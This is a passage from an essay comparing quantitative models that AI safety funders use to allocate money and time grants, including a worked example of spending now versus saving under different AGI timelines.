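Worldviews can disagree about which fund is best, and philosophers have proposed many ways to reach a compromise. The model used nine of these methods in May and now uses six, and it averages the allocations they recommend. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the first round distributed more than $700,000 this way across all causes. Manifund expects philanthropists to give far more than that, about $1.85 billion, to AI safety alone this year.

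Users can enter a multiplier for each fund to show how developments in AI, other than extinction, would change its cost-effectiveness. They could use scenario weights to calculate this multiplier. Suppose a user thinks that in Early a fund would do twice as much good as estimated, in Middle the same amount, and in Late half as much. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the multiplier is 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.15. If she raises the probability of Early to 0.6 and lowers the others to 0.3 and 0.1, it becomes 1.55. She has to do this calculation herself because the model accepts only the final multiplier.

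The model also divides the future into six periods, from the next few years to more than 500 years away. The periods refer to when people or animals benefit, not when AI arrives, so a grant that prevents an AI takeover in 2028 would produce benefits in all six. Rethink Priorities told a reader that putting any weight meaningfully above zero on the last period gives projects to prevent extinction a very large score. The recommended allocation is less extreme because it draws on 14 worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight.

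This model would not help a funder choose between Projects A, B and C. In May it included only one AI safety fund, Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, so a funder could use it to decide how much to give to AI safety but not whether to prepare for an early or late arrival.

### A model of when to spend

Timelines are central to the model that Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published with the Center on Long-Term Risk in October 2022. In the model, a single funder controls all philanthropic money for AI safety and decides how much to spend each year. The funder can pay for research or for influence over the companies developing AI, and unspent money earns interest.

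In the model, research and sway build up over time and together determine how prepared people are. The model uses an S-shaped curve to convert preparedness into the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives in a given year. It multiplies this chance by the probability that AGI arrives that year and sums the results over all years. The software then searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

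The model applies the weighting rule with a scenario for every possible AGI arrival date. The user enters the probability that AGI will have arrived by each of two dates, and the software fits a curve through the two points. A user could enter new dates in a minute, but most current forecasts are for other milestones, such as the Automated Coder.

With Cook's best guesses for the other inputs, these are the approximate shares of the money that funders should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030:

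| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Their write-up gives slightly different figures elsewhere for the last two hard cases. The community was spending 3 per cent at most, so the recommended rate was higher in every case. A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is close, but a reason to save if it is decades away. The reason to save is that a funder on the flat bottom of the success curve may need a larger fortune to reach the steep part.

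The model also gives a cost for reducing risk. The funder starts with $4 billion and has a 31.7 per cent chance of success, after a discount for other catastrophes that might come first. An extra $400 million raises that chance to 33.2 per cent, at a cost of about $270 million per percentage point, or $27,000 per microdoom. This is about one forty-fifth of the figure quoted from Impact List. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and Cook and Corlouer assume that the funder spends every dollar at the best possible time, but a gap that wide shows that the absolute numbers are very uncertain.

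Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each input, and sometimes no more. His starting sum, based on the wealth of donors in the effective altruism movement, is out of date because it includes $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune collapsed the following month. The recommended percentages are therefore out of date too, but anyone can still use the equations with new inputs.

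### Following a grant through the model

Suppose funders spend $100 million a year on AI safety research and a donor adds $10 million in 2027. Suppose also that AGI arrives in 2028 in the Early scenario, 2033 in the Middle scenario and 2045 in the Late scenario. To keep the calculation short, I include only research, which the model's settings allow.

 

The other inputs are Cook's best guesses where he gives them and invented where he doesn't:

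- Research output grows with spending to the power 0.3, so spending 10 per cent more in 2027 adds 2.9 per cent to that year's output.
- Research loses 3 per cent of its usefulness each year as AI methods change.
- The field starts with a stock of research equal to ten years' output at the 2027 rate. It would have a 50 per cent chance of success with fifteen years' output, and each extra year's output multiplies the odds of success by 1.22 (these figures are invented).
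- Success counts for 2 per cent less with each year that passes, because another catastrophe might come first.

| | Early (2028) | Middle (2033) | Late (2045) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Chance of success without the grant | 30% | 44% | 72% |
| Extra research still useful, as a share of a year's output | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Percentage points the grant adds | 0.118 | 0.120 | 0.068 |
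| The same after the yearly discount | 0.115 | 0.106 | 0.047 |

Weighting the last row by the probabilities gives 0.091 percentage points. If the donor instead saved the money until 2032, it would grow to about $15.3 million at Cook's long-run interest rate of 8.5 per cent. Spending it then would achieve nothing in Early but add 0.185 points in Middle and 0.083 in Late after the discount, for a weighted total of 0.099. So with these probabilities the donor should wait.

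The choice changes with the timelines, and also with two corrections from earlier sections that the model leaves out:

| | Spend in 2027 | Save until 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.091 | 0.099 |
| Earlier timelines (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.106 | 0.064 |
| Original probabilities, with success worth 1, 1.4 and 0.8 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Original probabilities, minus work others would do (20%, 50%, 80%) | 0.052 | 0.042 |

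If the probabilities of Middle and Late stay in a ratio of 4 to 3, spending now is better whenever Early is more than about 34 per cent likely. Moving to the earlier timelines raises the value of an immediate grant by only 16 per cent, but it cuts the value of waiting by more than a third. The new forecast therefore has little effect on whether the grant is worth making, but it changes the best time to make it.

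*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates the gain from such a change of plan in the full model. A funder who was almost certain of medium timelines and became almost certain of short ones would gain 40 per cent by switching to the new best schedule. A funder who moved from short to medium timelines would gain 20 per cent.

In this example, the same grant has 2.4 times as much influence in Early as in Late, and 2.2 times as much in Middle as in Late. Levin's multipliers imply ratios of 9 and 3. Much of the difference arises because the example's ratios include work that others would do anyway. Subtracting that work, as in the last row of the table, raises them to 9.7 and 5.6. The match with Levin's 9 is partly luck, since the shares are invented, but a model that leaves out other people's work will tend to undervalue early scenarios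 if the field is going to grow.

Cook and Corlouer expect their model's biggest weakness to be that it leaves out outside research, especially for people with long timelines. A user can raise the discount rate to allow for the chance that someone else solves the problem first, but that treats the solution as a sudden surprise rather than something funders could foresee. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, so it can't be used to evaluate a campaign for a slowdown.

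### How the models compare

| Model | Stakes separate from tractability | Falling returns | Replaceability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Counts research years, so it measures neither directly | Headline figures are averages | Counts only research the programme caused | Expected values from rough guesses |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Yes | Estimates impact at the current level of spending | Charges research projects for other uses of their money | Random draws, with inputs independent |
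| Rethink Priorities, 2026 | Largely, through worldviews | Yes, after each $2 million | Mostly left out | Ranges, worldviews and attitudes to risk |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022 | Every success has the same value before discounting | Yes | Only through the discount rate | Probabilities for AGI dates, single values for most other inputs |

How much the first column matters depends on the decision. In the 2023 cross-cause model, the value of preventing extinction depended mainly on guesses about how long humanity would survive and how fast it would settle other star systems. Two projects that prevent the same takeover save the same future, so these guesses cancel out when a funder compares them, but they can determine the result when she compares AI safety with malaria nets. A funder can therefore trust a model's ranking of two AI grants more than its ranking of AI against other causes,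 provided the two grants help in similar scenarios.

Diminishing returns are hard to measure even where the data are good. One input to the 2026 model is the number of hens that a campaign against cages helps per dollar. To estimate what the next dollar would do, Rethink Priorities took a charity's average results over ten years and cut them by 70 per cent, which it called a rough guess. AI safety funds have no comparable count of results to start from.

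On replaceability, Rethink Priorities says that funders' reactions to each other are hard to model because nobody has data on what each funder would otherwise have done. It chose funds that stay in touch with others in their field, which should reduce the problem. It also suggests the problem may be worse in fields with more money, where several funders could make any given grant, and AI safety is becoming such a field.

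Drawing inputs at random accounts for uncertainty about each input but not for correlations between inputs. Rethink Priorities gives an extreme example in which projects are more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would spread fastest through space. The expected value of work to prevent extinction could then be massively negative.

### What Coefficient Giving has disclosed

Coefficient Giving's public statements describe a standard that grants must meet but don't give a number for it. When the organization was still called Open Philanthropy, staff member lukeprog wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for one kind of work. After years of searching, the organization had found only a few opportunities above its bar for expected impact on catastrophic risks from AI.

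Grantmakers can apply the equal-returns rule simply by sharing a bar, a minimum impact per dollar below which they all reject projects. The last dollar each of them spends will then do roughly the same good, and nobody has to compare each grant with every other. But this works only if grantmakers measure impact in the same way. Suppose one judges projects as if Early were certain, and another judges them by their average over all scenarios. Project A scores 6 with the first and 2.2 with the second, so with a bar of 3, the first would fund it and the second would reject it.

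Levin's multipliers come from Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal survey, about which little is known. He says on Multiplier that he used the median answers, but he doesn't give the question's wording, the number of respondents, or how far they disagreed. He thought the arguments for higher ratios were about as good as those for lower ones.

It would be useful to know how much the answers varied. If five people put the influence of work before 2029 at 1, 1, 3, 10 and 30 times that of later work, the median is 3 but the average is 9. The right figure for an expected-value calculation is closer to the average, if all five people deserve equal trust. The survey predates the large increase in AI safety funding in 2026 and METR's study of Anthropic, and either could have changed the answers.

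### Judgement or a model

Funders have good reasons not to choose grants solely by a model's estimates. A comment on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* quotes GiveWell, which builds detailed models of health charities but doesn't choose programmes solely by their estimated cost-effectiveness. It uses the models mainly to compare programmes and to check that it has considered the relevant issues. The commenter points out that GiveWell can compare its estimates with what happens, because feedback is much clearer in global health. AI safety funders can't check their estimates in the same way, because nobody can count the takeovers that a grant prevented.

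Grantmakers also have little time to build models. Based on the rate of grantmaking that *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* gives for a new grantmaker, each week spent on a model delays about $600,000 in grants. A week of modeling could be worthwhile for a $160 million grant, but probably not for a $20,000 one.

Rethink Priorities replies that funders who rely on judgement still use a model in their heads. They have to keep values, forecasts and attitudes to risk in mind at once and apply them consistently to every option, which Rethink Priorities considers impossible in practice. People then rely on whatever seems most salient, and nobody can check how they reached their decision. If funders write down their assumptions, two people who disagree can find the assumption they disagree about and see how much it matters.

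That argument is strongest for the parts of a decision that people easily forget. In the grant example, subtracting the work that others would do changed the answer from waiting to spending. A funder who relied on her general impression of the project might never have considered this step, but a reader of Cook and Corlouer's model can see that the model omits it. The argument is weaker for the numbers, because writing down a guess about influence in 2045 doesn't make it more accurate.

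A model can also hide its builders' judgements. Nick Laing, commenting on the announcement of the Cross-Cause Fund, worried that many of the researchers had backgrounds in animal welfare or catastrophic risks and none seemed to specialise in global health. He thought the project might involve hundreds of subjective decisions that could each lean slightly in the same direction. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities disputed his account of who had done the work, but agreed that no organisation in effective altruism, including his own, was unbiased on this question. Davis said this was a reason to publish the assumptions and let critics find specific mistakes. Rethink Priorities also discloses that it has received grants from Longview Philanthropy, whose AI fund is one of those it assesses.

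After the first distribution, a reader asked how Rethink Priorities had arrived at a range of 3.6 to 22 hens helped per dollar. A researcher checked and found that the 22 was a typing error for 29. The correction made little difference to the allocation, but outsiders could not have caught a similar error in a private spreadsheet.

*GiveWell for AI safety* describes an attempt to bring the same openness to AI safety organisations. Its author spent about 20 hours on it and expected to write something quite different after 100 hours, but published anyway because GiveWell had also published work while it was still learning in its early years. A large funder could be similarly open without building a full model. For each major grant, it could publish a rough estimate of the grant's influence if AI research is automated before 2029, in the early 2030s or later, along with the probabilities it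 used. Outsiders could then substitute their own probabilities and see which grants they would still make.
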